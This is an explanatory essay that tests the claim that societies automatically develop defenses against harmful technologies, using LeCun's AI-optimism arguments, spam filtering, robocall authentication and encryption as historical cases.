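# Do societies automatically develop defenses against disruptive technologies? The historical evidence

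## The claim and how it can be tested

New technologies bring new harms, and people usually find ways to reduce them. After cars began killing pedestrians, governments set speed limits and ran road-safety campaigns. After doctors linked cigarettes to lung cancer, smoking eventually fell in most rich countries. A *countermeasure*, or *defense*, is anything that reduces the harm a technology does, whether a device, a law, an institution or a habit. Some optimists about artificial intelligence (AI) argue from this history that because people have found a countermeasure to every dangerous technology so far, they will find one for AI too, and that AI itself will provide much of the defense.

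The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has made this argument for years. He was a senior AI scientist at Facebook, later Meta, when he made the remarks quoted here. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a 2019 Facebook exchange in which he defended an early version. He wrote that a second machine built only to neutralize an evil superintelligent one "will win every time" if both have similar computing resources. In January 2024 he told TIME that badly behaved AI would run into "smarter, good AIs taking them down", and he compared those good AIs to police and armies. He used the police comparison again in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, released on 7 March 2024, describing "my smart AI police against your rogue AI" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*).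 Fridman asked whether this meant that nobody would ever get far ahead in the race, and LeCun answered with a claim about all of history: "whenever there is a progress someplace, there is a countermeasure".

Fridman replied "Mostly yes" but raised nuclear weapons as a case where it mattered a great deal who got there first. LeCun did not accept the parallel, because he expects AI to improve gradually, with no single decisive event, and each breakthrough to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a lead. When pressed, then, he makes his rule conditional on gradual progress and rapid spread.

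The historical part of the argument can be checked, which is unusual in this debate. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to break down the arguments of Fridman's guests into premises, which it sorted into facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and values. It classes LeCun's sentence about countermeasures as a premise of fact. This is one of four premises in one of his three parallel arguments that catastrophic AI risks are manageable. The others are his premise about rapid spread and two about personal AI assistants that will block manipulative messages as a spam filter does. The paper also compares LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of a superintelligent system is impossible. It traces their disagreement to forecasts and causal beliefs, such as how fast capability will arrive and whether people can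 recover from a failure. The paper does not judge whether any premise is true, but past cases bear on both LeCun's premise and the question of recovery.

Scott Adams, the cartoonist who created *Dilbert*, came to a similar rule, which he called "Adams' Law of Slow-Moving Disasters". *Review of Scott Adams' "How to Fail at Almost Everything"* quotes him as telling the reviewer by phone that "any disaster we see coming with plenty of advance notice gets fixed". He applied the law to the Singularity, the hypothetical point at which machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence. He thought the Singularity was very probable and likely to turn out all right.

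A reader's comment beneath the 2016 essay *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* quotes a longer version of the claim, with examples. Thomas Malthus predicted famine, and farmers improved their methods. People expected a global nuclear war, and it has not happened. Oil was supposed to run out, and American debt was supposed to wreck the economy. Other readers quickly disputed these examples. They objected that Malthus had predicted hunger only if population grew without limit, and that debt can grow while the deficit shrinks. They also pointed out that the Soviet Union's peaceful collapse surprised almost everyone, so it is hardly a case of people foreseeing a disaster and averting it. This last objection is the most damaging, because the absence of war could be the result of either luck or a working defense.

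Adams's law also has conditions. The disaster must be slow, and people must see it coming. Unless someone defines these conditions in advance, no case can disprove the law, because a defender can always say afterwards that a disaster was too fast or too hard to see. Readers of the review had a similar problem when they proposed tobacco, overfishing and the transatlantic slave trade as disasters that people had not fixed in time, because they could not agree on what "in time" meant. One reader regarded tobacco as more or less dealt with, since the United States had reduced its death toll within a few decades and poorer countries would probably follow. Another called it a plain failure, because worldwide deaths were still rising some sixty years after researchers had established the danger. The two largely agreed on the numbers but disagreed about whose deaths to count and by what date.

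### What "automatic" can mean

Part of the trouble is the idea that defenses are automatic, which both men's rules suggest without containing the word. At least three claims hide in it:

1. The defense is *unforced*. It arises without deliberate public effort, because individuals protect themselves or because firms find it profitable.
2. The defense is *timely*. It is in wide use before the harm grows large.
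3. The defense is *bearable*. Society can absorb the whole bill, meaning both the damage done while people waited and the price of the defense itself.

A single case can support one of these and refute another, as the Y2K bug shows. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, and many computers would have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Firms and governments repaired their systems before midnight on 31 December 1999, and little went wrong. The defense was timely but not unforced, and *Sleepwalk bias* mentions Y2K among the disasters that people may have averted through hard work. It also helped that everyone knew the exact minute Y2K would strike. USC Dornsife's *Panic like it's 1999* contrasts this with climate change, where scientists decline to put hard dates on catastrophic events.

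Air travel is LeCun's favorite comparison, and he uses it to argue for something close to an unforced defense. He told Fridman that engineers made the turbojet reliable through decades of fine tuning, without a general principle of safety or a separate safety group at the manufacturers, because a better engine is also a safer one. He had made much the same point in 2023 in TIME's *Yann LeCun*, where the editors inserted a note that thousands of passengers had died as a result of the trial and error. Airliners did become very safe, and most people would probably call the death toll bearable, given that each crash killed a limited number of people and investigators could learn from the wreckage. But the defense came too late for the passengers in the early crashes. It also wasn't wholly unforced, since *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists aviation with nuclear energy, medicine and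 finance as fields that built up standards and regulatory institutions to manage their hazards.

LeCun's police analogy has the same problem. Taxpayers fund the police and legislatures write the laws they enforce, so a police force is a deliberate, public defense. The analogy supports the claim that societies can defend themselves against dangerous actors, but not that they do so without trying. LeCun's argument may not depend on that stronger claim, since he told TIME that building safe systems would be "a long, arduous process".

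Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, take a middle position. Some adaptation does happen spontaneously, they write, but it usually benefits from planning and effort. Their example is British road deaths: pedestrians became more careful by themselves, and speed limits and safety campaigns did part of the work too. They offer this as an illustration, and they do not try to measure how much each cause contributed. Still, the distinction matters for anyone who wants to use history as a reason to relax. If past defenses were timely because people were alarmed and went to work, then the record is an argument for going to work. (A forecast of disaster can even prevent the disaster it predicts.)

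### From threat to defense

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which people identify and assess a risk, look for possible responses, put the best ones into effect, measure the results, and then start again. For historical cases it helps to treat the repetition as a separate step, because some threats change in response to the defense. The steps are then noticing the harm, finding a remedy, deploying it, and keeping up with changes in the threat, and delays can occur at any of them.

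Slow harms are easy to miss. A Wilson Center report on slow-moving threats comes to nearly the opposite conclusion from Adams, saying that such problems "seldom galvanize people to action" even when they get attention. The report's explanation is that human brains did not evolve to notice and respond to large, gradual dangers, and it adds that the media put little effort into covering them. If that is right, a society has more time to respond to a slow harm but is less inclined to use it. The causes of a harm can also be hard to identify. Bernardi and colleagues expect this to be a particular problem with AI, because they think it contributes to harm in more indirect and less predictable ways than smoking does.

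Once people have noticed a harm, someone has to find a remedy, which sometimes requires an invention, such as the airbag. *Sleepwalk bias* lists problems that prove technically harder than first thought among the conditions under which societies fail to act. But many remedies are not technical. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into handing over access to its files. The company can take countermeasures that interrupt the harm at different points. It can make its employees' contact details harder to get, so that the criminal has fewer people to write to. It can also train staff to spot the emails, or plant misleading documents among the real ones so that whatever the criminal steals is worth less.

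*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) observes that understanding a new technology's effects and developing a response already takes years. If AI systems begin to automate AI research, AI may advance faster, but computers may not speed up the human and institutional parts of the response.

*Deployment* means putting a defense that already works into wide use. This can be very slow. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to adopt measures against smoking after people widely understood its effects. They write that known remedies can go unused because some of the people who need to act don't know about them, because the relevant organizations lack money or skill, or because the remedies only work if several countries adopt them together.

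Incentives also matter. When a harm is an *externality*, meaning that it falls on people other than those who cause it, an unforced defense is unlikely, because the people best placed to install it gain nothing by doing so. The owners of a coal-burning factory pay for the coal but not for their neighbors' lung disease, so a chimney filter is pure expense to them. A homeowner who buys a lock, by contrast, is protected by it. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who argued with LeCun in the 2019 exchange, explained externalities as the things that a system's stated objective leaves out and that the system damages as it pursues the objective. He considered air pollution a relatively easy case because a government can measure and tax emissions, unless the polluter is too powerful. Manipulation of what people want and believe is much harder to price.

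Burglars change their tools when locks improve, so locks have to keep improving too. Pollutants don't adapt to filters in this way. The outcome of a contest like the one between burglars and locks depends heavily on the *offense-defense balance*, which is the cost of a given attack compared with the cost of defending against it. If a $20 crowbar opens a $500 door, the balance favors the burglar. Having many doors to protect can tilt it further, because a burglar needs only one weak door on the street, while the residents have to strengthen all of them.

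LeCun claimed in 2019 that for AI this balance favors the defender, saying that a specialized defensive machine wins every time at equal resources. His only support was a general maxim that specialized machines beat general ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the balance between offensive and defensive AI uncertain, and describes current efforts to make society more resilient as uneven and largely untested. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also points out that safeguards that improve exactly as fast as the threat will remain inadequate if they were inadequate at the start.

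### Four dates

The argument over tobacco shows what a fair test needs. For each case one can look for four dates:

1. the first serious harm, or the first credible warning of it;
2. the first defense that worked;
3. the point at which that defense was in wide use;
4. the point at which the harm fell.

The *lag* is the time from the first date to the third. A long gap between the first and second dates means that people were slow to notice the harm or that the remedy was hard to find. A long gap between the second and third means that a remedy existed but people did not use it, and different people are usually to blame for that. If the harm falls late or never falls, the defense may be weak, the threat may have adapted, or the damage may take years to appear, as with cancers that follow decades of smoking. *Residual harm* is the harm that continues after the defense is in wide use.

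The length of the lag depends on which event it is counted from. The Y2K warnings came years before any harm, so the lag counted from the first warning was long, even though the damage was slight. Counted from the first serious harm, the defense was early. Either starting point is valid, but two cases are comparable only if both lags are counted from the same kind of event. The test must also specify where a defense has to be in "wide use". The reader who called tobacco a failure proposed 2000 as the latest acceptable date for a worldwide peak in smoking deaths, arguing that rates in developed countries had started falling by then and nothing made this impossible elsewhere. The date is debatable, but setting one makes Adams's law falsifiable.

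Residual harm is often the hardest quantity to measure correctly. LeCun told TIME in 2023 that the share of hate speech on Facebook "taken down automatically" had reached 95% the previous year, up from about 25% five years earlier. However, the figure Meta publishes for this purpose is the share of *removed* posts that its software found before any user reported them. It excludes posts that nobody removed, so it doesn't show how much hate speech remained and can approach 100% while much of the harm continues.

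### What delay costs

How much does a longer lag matter? If a harm is growing, a great deal. Suppose it starts at 1 unit a month and doubles every six months, and suppose that the defense, once in wide use, stops it completely. After $t$ months the harm is running at $2^{t/6}$ units a month, and the total over a lag of $L$ months is

$$H(L)=\int_0^L 2^{t/6}\,dt=\frac{6}{\ln 2}\left(2^{L/6}-1\right)\approx 8.66\left(2^{L/6}-1\right).$$

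| Lag (months) | Harm per month at the end | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 9 |
| 12 | 4 | 26 |
| 18 | 8 | 61 |
| 24 | 16 | 130 |
| 36 | 64 | 545 |

A 12-month lag causes about 26 units of damage and a 24-month lag about 130, so doubling the lag makes the damage five times as large. More than half of the 130 units, about 69, occur in the last six months.

Cutting the lag from 24 months to 18 saves the same 69 units whether the six months come out of noticing, research or deployment. If the later steps take as long as before, noticing a threat six months sooner brings the whole sequence forward. This removes the last six months of the lag, when harm is greatest, even though harm is still small when the threat is noticed.

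The growth rate matters as much as the lag. If the harm stayed at 1 unit a month, it would total 12 units over a 12-month lag and 24 over a 24-month lag. If it started at that rate but doubled every three months, the totals would be about 65 and 1,100. The fact that a society withstood a ten-year lag against a slowly growing harm is therefore very little evidence about whether it could withstand the same lag against a fast-growing one.

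Now suppose the defense is only partly effective. It arrives at month 12, when the harm is 4 units a month, and cuts it by 90%, to 0.4 units a month. If the underlying threat keeps doubling every six months, the harm will be back at 4 units a month in about 20 months. The defense has delayed the harm, but whether it does more than that depends on how people use those 20 months.

The calculation takes the lag as given, but the lag may depend on how widely the technology has spread. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) sketches a mathematical model in which a technology can pass from a harmful state to a safe one, at a rate that stays level or falls as the scale of use increases. The paper assumes this relationship and offers no evidence for it from past cases. If it holds, a late start can lead to further delay, because the technology will be in wider use by then and its harms may take longer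 to fix.

Real harms stop doubling when few potential victims remain or people change their habits, so the figures for long lags are probably too high for many threats. The figures can also be too low, because adding up units of harm assumes that damage at month 20 is the same kind as damage at month 2, and that society can still respond. Bernardi and colleagues warn that some harms could become permanent if they go unchecked even for a while. Their example is a shock to the labor market that sets off wider instability, which would be harder to repair than the first job losses. For such a threat, the total in the table matters much less than whether the defense is in use before the damage becomes irreversible.

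## Spam filters, and why the same success did not come to phone calls

The spam filter, LeCun's model for protective AI assistants, is probably the most familiar computer defense that works. Its builders had room for error, because a junk email usually wastes only a second or two of its recipient's time. They could look at what got through and try again the next morning. Junk phone calls, like junk emails, are very cheap to make. Congress passed a law to make the calls harder to disguise, but the defense against them has achieved much less than spam filters have.

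### Why email was easy to abuse

Email's designers gave it no way to check who a sender is. The sending computer states a return address and the receiving computer accepts it, just as a post office will carry a letter with any return address on the envelope. But letters need stamps, and email is nearly free. In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) put the response rate for spam at 15 per million at best, against 3,000 per million for a mail-order catalog. Spammers could still make a living at that rate. In a second article, Graham (2002) cited one who charged $22,000 to email 250 million addresses, a little under $0.0001 a message.

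Recipients bear the rest of the burden. If a million people each spend one second deleting a message, they lose about 278 hours. The economists Justin Rao and David Reiley estimated in *The Economics of Spam* (2012) that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. The damage was therefore about 100 times the revenue.

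This is an externality, which usually makes a defense less likely to develop without being forced. But spam harmed the customers of mail providers, who could leave for a competitor with a better filter, and the providers themselves had to carry and store the junk. So the companies best placed to block spam also had a good reason to do it.

### Rules, then probabilities

Programmers wrote the first filters as lists of rules, such as discarding any message that begins "Dear Friend". These rules worked surprisingly well at first. Graham found that filtering on the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam, but it also caught 1.2% of his legitimate mail. At that rate, someone who gets 1,000 real messages a month would lose 12 of them. A harmless item that a detector wrongly flags as harmful is called a *false positive*, and Graham thought that for most users losing a real email was about ten times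 as bad as receiving a spam. He spent about six months adding rules and found that the last few percent of spam were very hard to catch without losing more real mail.

He then had a program work out the signs for itself. It starts with a pile of spam and a pile of legitimate mail, about 4,000 messages of each in his case, and compares how often each word turns up in the two. If "cash" occurs in 200 of 1,000 spams and 3 of 500 legitimate messages, its spam probability is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.006), or about 0.97. (Graham's own program counted every legitimate occurrence twice, which would lower the figure for "cash" to about 0.94, so that it erred on the side of letting mail through.)

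When a new message arrives, the program picks the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

$$P=\frac{p_1p_2\cdots p_{15}}{p_1p_2\cdots p_{15}+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_{15})}$$

If a message has only two words that count as evidence, with spam probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the filter multiplies them to get 0.72, multiplies the remainders to get 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and calculates a score of 0.72/(0.72 + 0.02), or about 0.97. Two suspicious words together are stronger evidence than either alone. Adding a word that hardly ever appears in the recipient's spam, such as a friend's surname with a probability of 0.05, lowers the score to 0.036/(0.036 + 0.019), or about 0.65. Graham's filter discarded only messages that scored above 0.9, so it would let this one through.

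The formula is Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating a probability on evidence, with two simplifying assumptions that Graham (2003) spelled out in *Better Bayesian Filtering*. It assumes that a message is as likely to be spam as not before the filter checks its words, and that words occur independently of each other. The second assumption is false, which makes the filter overconfident. An email containing both "sex" (0.97 on its own) and "sexy" (0.99) gets a 99.97% chance of being spam, although either word adds little evidence once the other is known. This overconfidence matters less than it might seem, because the filter only has to sort mail into two piles.

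Between 10 December 2002 and 10 January 2003, Graham received about 1,750 spams, and four reached his inbox. He also had three false positives. Two were newsletters he had never asked for, and the third was a genuine message from someone in Egypt who wrote entirely in capitals. Graham, a programmer, was testing his own filter on his own mail, and he warned that five false positives in about 7,740 legitimate messages was too small a sample to trust.

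Two research groups presented Bayesian spam filters in 1998, but no one made the idea good enough to use until 2002. The better of the two early filters caught 92% of spam with 1.16% false positives, which is too many for most people. Graham thought they did worse than his filter mainly because they ignored the headers, the technical lines that record where a message came from, and partly because of a small training set of 160 spams. By December 2002 there were more than 30 statistical filters, including ones from Apple and Microsoft's MSN. Graham's explanation was that spam had become bad enough for people to pay attention. Spam had become a serious nuisance in the late 1990s, so the lag was probably well under ten years, and no government had to order anyone to install a filter.

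### How the spammers answered

Spammers tried misspelling words, for example by writing "Freee" or replacing the letter O with a zero. This defeats a rule that looks for the exact word, but it backfires against a statistical filter. Legitimate email rarely contains such misspellings, so they soon become stronger signs of spam than the correct spellings.

Spammers also hid their words inside pictures, which proved harder to catch than Graham had expected. He thought the links and headers around the picture would give the spam away. In 2006 and 2007 spammers sent enormous quantities of image spam, changing a few pixels in each copy so that no two matched. Filter makers had to add software that could read or recognize the images before this kind of spam died down.

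Graham also didn't think spammers could get past filters by padding messages with innocent words. The most innocent words are the names of a person's friends and the vocabulary of their job, which spammers had no way to learn. For the same reason, he wanted every user to train a personal filter. He was pessimistic about filters shared across a network, because a spammer can test a message against one and adjust the message until it passes.

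The industry mostly took a different approach, and large providers blocked much of their spam with *blacklists*, which are lists of network addresses that send spam. The mail server looks up the address of the connecting computer and, if it is on the list, refuses the connection without reading the message. A sender can easily fake the return address, but faking the network address is much harder because the two computers have to exchange data for the connection to work. Rao and Reiley reported that Yahoo rejected about 80% of incoming mail this way. Graham pointed out that the method is crude, because a content filter that makes a mistake tends to lose mail that sounds like spam, whereas a blacklist loses mail from people who use internet providers whose addresses are on the list.

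Blacklists forced spammers to keep changing machines. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) described how blacklists, along with a campaign to close badly configured mail servers, had driven spammers to more sophisticated methods, including *botnets*. These are networks of ordinary people's computers that criminals have infected and control remotely. Each infected computer gave spammers a new address to use until it was blacklisted, and replacements were cheap. A thousand infected computers in Western countries cost roughly $200, and a thousand in Asia cost $5 to $10.

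Spammers could also send from free webmail accounts, since other providers could hardly blacklist all of Yahoo or Hotmail. Webmail providers responded with CAPTCHAs, puzzles such as distorted letters that people could read and the software of the time mostly couldn't. Spammers then paid people to solve them. Marti Motoyama and colleagues studied these solving services in 2010 and found that much of the labor was in low-wage countries. Prices were around $1 per thousand puzzles, or a tenth of a cent each, about what it cost to send ten messages. CAPTCHAs therefore added a small cost to each new account, which hurt spammers who needed a new one every few messages but made little difference if they could send hundreds from each.

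### Did the spammers give up?

Graham predicted that if filters became good enough, "the spammers will actually stop sending it", because spam would no longer be profitable. A filter that stops 95% of spam cuts spammers' revenue by a factor of 20, and one that stops 99.5% cuts it by a factor of 200. He calculated that if response rates fell a hundredfold, the $22,000 mailing would be worth $220, which probably wouldn't cover the spammer's costs.

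Eight years later, 88% of all email was spam, according to Rao and Reiley's figures for 2010. Graham had foreseen one way he might be wrong. Spammers write to a million people to reach the fifteen who respond, so filters had to protect those fifteen, and he suspected they were also the users least likely to train one. He urged the big email providers to ship filters that needed no effort from users, and to a large extent they did.

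The other weak point was the cost of sending. Suppose a spammer pays $100 to send a million messages, 15 people buy something, and each sale earns the spammer a $20 commission. The mailing brings in $300, for a profit of $200. A filter that stops 95% of the messages cuts the income to $15, so the mailing loses $85, as Graham expected. But if a botnet lowers the cost of sending a million messages to $10, the mailing makes $5 again, and the spammer can get back to $200 by sending 40 million messages. A better filter can therefore increase the amount of spam sent while reducing the amount people see. Graham was right that filters would keep spam out of inboxes but wrong about how much would be sent, and somebody still has to pay for the computers that discard it.

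Attacking the botnets directly did reduce spam. The largest botnet in Levchenko and colleagues' data was Rustock, which supplied about 90% of the spam links they collected from captive infected machines in late 2010. In March 2011 Microsoft obtained a court order, and US marshals seized the servers that controlled Rustock's roughly one million infected computers. Within days, worldwide spam volume fell by about a third, according to the security company Symantec. However, the merchants who had paid for Rustock's messages still had goods to sell and could hire other botnets.

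### Cutting off the money

Levchenko and colleagues therefore looked for the part of the business that was hardest to replace. Over three months in 2010 they collected nearly a billion spam links for drugs, fake luxury goods and pirated software, visited the sites, and placed more than 100 orders to see who handled each step. Domain names cost under $1 in bulk and web hosting was plentiful, but just three banks handled the card payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study, weighted by how much spam promoted them. These banks were hard to replace, because a new merchant account takes days or weeks to set up and few banks will knowingly take such customers. The paper proposed that American card-issuing banks refuse these transactions, and argued that the issuers could update a list of offending banks faster than spammers could find new ones.

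Something close to this then happened, though mostly to protect trademarks. Visa tightened its rules on online pharmacies and counterfeit goods in June 2011. Brand owners began placing undercover orders, tracing the merchant account that took the money, and complaining to the card networks, which could fine the bank that held the account. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 sales programs (the businesses that run the online shops and pay spammers a commission) over two years. Whenever an account stopped appearing, they checked what happened to their next order from the same program.

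| Next order after an account disappeared | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No successful order | 18% | 21% |

Complaints clearly forced sellers to change banks, which can be expensive. A bank may hold back 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for three to six months, and a seller who has to leave can lose more than $1 million of that money. But complaints barely changed the share of sellers who could no longer take payment, which was 21% with complaints and 18% without. Closure was more common after complaints only in the pirated-software market, where 6 of 16 accounts that drew complaints led to no further sales, compared with 8 of 44 without complaints. For pharmacies, the figures were 4 of 32 and 26 of 141.

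McCoy and colleagues think the software campaign worked because one manufacturer complained about every program and then about every new account the programs opened, so no bank had a reason to take the business. By late 2011 a participant in a Russian-language forum was reporting that all the software programs had closed. A Latvian bank that several of them used collapsed at about the same time for unrelated reasons, which makes the effect of the complaints harder to isolate. The pharmacies had more money and faced less consistent pressure. They moved to other banks and screened customers to keep out undercover buyers, and fourteen programs at some point telephoned buyers to check their orders.

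The remedy also works only against spam that sells something by credit card. It doesn't stop *phishing* emails, which trick readers into handing over passwords or money, because the senders don't need a merchant account.

### Spam since the filters won

Most people with a large mail provider now see little spam, but spammers still send a great deal. The security company Kaspersky (2026) put spam at 44.99% of global email traffic in 2025. This figure and the one for 2010 are different measures, so they don't show that spam's share has halved. Kaspersky's figure comes from the traffic its own products observe, and such counts depend heavily on whether they include messages that a blacklist turned away. Kaspersky also counted more than 144 million malicious or unwanted attachments that its users encountered in 2025, 15% more than the year before, so the remaining harm has shifted toward fraud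 and infection.

Researchers at Columbia, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda estimated that AI was generating 51% of spam by April 2025 (Wang, 2025, *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*). For business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain money, the figure was 14%. The researchers checked their detectors against emails from before the release of ChatGPT, when almost nobody was using language models to write spam. They found that attackers mostly used AI to fix grammar and test different versions of a message, and kept the same tactics. Barracuda had detected all the malicious emails in the study, so the results don't show how much AI-written mail got past the filter.

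Personalized mail may be a bigger change. In *A Plan for Spam* and the articles that followed it, Graham relied on spammers being unable to learn which words were innocent for a particular recipient. A language model that searches the web for a person's employer, projects and colleagues can find many of those words. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) tested such a system on 101 people. Ordinary scam emails got 12% of recipients to click, while emails by human experts and fully automated AI emails both got 54%. Those rates are rough because the sample was small, but *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* found an effect in the same direction among 7,700 participants, with personalized AI emails getting almost three times the click rate of generic ones at minimal cost per message. Targeted fraud used to require a person to research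 each victim, which limited how much of it there could be. These experiments tested whether people would click, not whether filters would catch the emails, so they mainly show how much more people now depend on filters to protect them.

### What filtering cost

Spam filters still flag some legitimate mail, and people still spend time solving CAPTCHAs. Filtering by content also requires software to scan everyone's mail.

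Filtering also favors large mail providers. A provider with hundreds of millions of users can learn of a new spam campaign from the first few thousand who press the spam button, and then protect everyone else. A small firm that runs its own mail server has no such warning. It also has trouble sending mail, because blacklists and reputation systems count a lack of history against an address, and its ordinary messages end up in junk folders. Both problems push people toward a few big companies, which can then set terms for everyone else. Since February 2024, for instance, Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to authenticate their mail, closing part of the gap that email's designers had left. Spam is surely not the only reason for the concentration, since free storage and better software also attracted users, and it is hard to say how much filtering contributed.

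### Robocalls

A *robocall* is an automated phone call that usually plays a recorded message. Calls became very cheap once they could travel over the internet, and callers can *spoof*, or fake, the number on the recipient's screen. Congress mandated a defense from the start with the 2019 TRACED Act, which required phone companies to adopt STIR/SHAKEN, a way of authenticating caller ID.

The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposed rules from the federal telecommunications regulator, describes how the system works. The company that puts a call onto the network attaches a digital signature with a grade from A, the strongest assurance, to C, depending on how much it knows about its customer and the customer's right to use the number. The recipient's phone company checks the signature and can use the result in deciding whether to block the call or label it as suspicious.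 The signature identifies the company that vouched for the call but carries no information about what the caller intends to say.

Americans received about 15% fewer robocalls per day in July 2026 than in February 2021. YouMail, a company that sells a blocking app, counted 4.6 billion in the 28 days of February 2021, according to *Robocalls spike to pre-pandemic levels* (Morris, 2021). The figure for the 31 days of July 2026 was just over 4.35 billion, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026). Annual totals rose before they fell. YouMail counted more than 50 billion calls in 2021, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Scam Robocalls*, and 52.5 billion in 2025, according to Digital IT News' *YouMail Reports Robocall Volume Spikes in December*. The total for the twelve months to June 2026 was 48.7 billion, which YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June*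 (2026) calls the lowest since November 2022.

These counts include payment reminders and notifications, which Telecompetitor (2026) notes are often welcome. ConsumerAffairs puts telemarketing and suspected scams at 49% of the July calls, which is still 2.13 billion in a month. The situation may have improved modestly since 2021, but far less than it did for email.

One reason is that many calls arrive without a signature. TNS, which supplies phone networks with call-analysis tools, found that 85% of traffic among the seven largest carriers was signed in 2023, but only 17% of calls from those carriers to smaller ones arrived with a signature (TNS, 2024). For 2025, it again found 85% among the large carriers, and 17.5% between small ones (TNS, 2026). Its half-year report gives about 85% and 20% (TNS, 2026). The small-carrier figures don't all cover the same routes, but the gap has hardly changed.

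STIR/SHAKEN works only on internet-based phone networks. Older switches strip the signature from calls that pass through them, and smaller carriers say that replacing this equipment is expensive. In *AI robocall scams rise as small carriers lag on anti-spoofing rules*, Smalley described most of these carriers as out of compliance with the Act. That may be too harsh, because the FCC's rules cover only internet-based networks and grant some exemptions, so an unsigned call may be legal. Across the whole system, only 42.7% of calls arrived with a signature in March 2026, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from March 2026* (2026). The share was falling even as more companies gained authority to sign. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*, TransNexus raised the suspicion that some companies deliberately route calls through old equipment to hide which of them had signed.

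Even a signature with the top grade, an A, is weak evidence that a call is legitimate. TNS found an A on 17% of calls it had confirmed as spoofed. The FCC cites an analysis in which 89.4% of calls from the ten companies that originated the most robocalls carried an A. Some of those calls may have used numbers the callers were entitled to use, since a scammer can rent a number like anyone else. In that case the A would be correct, but the recipient would still have received a scam call.

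### Why phones were harder

A mail server receives the whole message before filtering it, so it can compare the words, links and headers with those of millions of earlier spams. A phone company has to judge a call before anyone speaks, with little to go on except the number, the route and the calling pattern. Bayesian filtering of the kind Graham built is impossible at that point because there is no text to filter. Scammers can change what they say, or add a cloned voice, without changing anything the phone company can see before the call is answered.

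Mistakes in blocking calls are also harder to undo. When a filter wrongly catches an email, the recipient can still find it in the junk folder, but a blocked call from a hospital may leave no record. FCC rules require companies that block calls to make all reasonable efforts not to block calls from emergency services.

The incentives also differ. A mail provider gains customers by blocking spam. The company that serves the person receiving a robocall has a similar motive, but by the time it sees the call, several others may have earned money by passing it along. The FCC says in its proposal that the wish for revenue discourages some carriers from making even basic checks on the companies they take calls from. It cites a comment from Numeracle, a firm that sells caller-identity services, that the companies where calls originate earn money from the volume of traffic, not its integrity. Numeracle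 has a commercial interest in saying so, but some carriers' behavior is consistent with its claim. Consumer advocates quoted by the FCC say other companies kept carrying calls from a provider called SK Teleco even after repeated traces had identified it as a source of scam calls.

Illegal calls have a bottleneck, much like the three banks. An analysis by the conference-call company ZipDX, cited by the FCC, found that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls and 45 for 90%, out of nearly 11,000 companies in the FCC's database. Cutting off a few dozen companies should be feasible. The software manufacturer in McCoy and colleagues' study showed that persistent pressure on a bottleneck can work, but it had good reason to keep complaining because it was losing sales to every pirate shop. Most carriers don't have as strong a reason to get a competitor's bad customers off the network.

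The FCC now wants to put pressure on carriers itself. In *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* (2026), Trusty wrote that companies had been deploying caller authentication for roughly five years, with "uneven results". Under the rules the FCC proposed in May 2026, every carrier would have to investigate the companies it accepts calls from, monitor them and act on what it finds. Carriers would also have to block unsigned internet calls at every point along the route, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The duty to investigate would begin no sooner than 12 months after the final rules are published, and carriers would have another six months to review existing partners. Even if the FCC adopts everything it proposed, full enforcement will come at least eight years after the TRACED Act.

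## Encryption: a strong defense that is slow to replace when it breaks

Encryption gives defenders a much larger advantage than spam filters did, since spammers could often respond to a better filter by sending more mail. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right *key*, a secret number, can read it. Making the key slightly longer makes it enormously harder to guess. Encryption is therefore one of the best examples for optimists about defenses. But the advantage lasts only as long as the underlying mathematics remains secure, and replacing a weakened method can take decades.

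### Why longer keys favor the defender

Computers store a key as a string of bits, each either 0 or 1. An $n$-bit key has $2^n$ possible values, so each added bit doubles the work of an attacker who tries them all, while the user hardly notices. AES, the cipher that protects most internet traffic, can use 128-bit or 256-bit keys. The 256-bit version scrambles the data in 14 rounds instead of 10, which requires about 40% more computation from the user but multiplies the work of trying every key by $2^{128}$, or about $3\times10^{38}$.

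An older cipher, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), had a key that was too short. The US government adopted it in 1977 with a 56-bit key, which has about $7.2\times10^{16}$ possible values. IBM had designed the cipher. The National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had persuaded IBM that 56 bits were enough. The cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman disagreed, estimating that same year that a $20 million machine could find a key in about a day.

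In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that tested about 90 billion encryption keys a second. It found the right one in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the possible keys. At the same speed, trying every 128-bit key would take about $1.2\times10^{20}$ years. A billion of these machines, each a million times faster than the original, would still need about 120,000 years.

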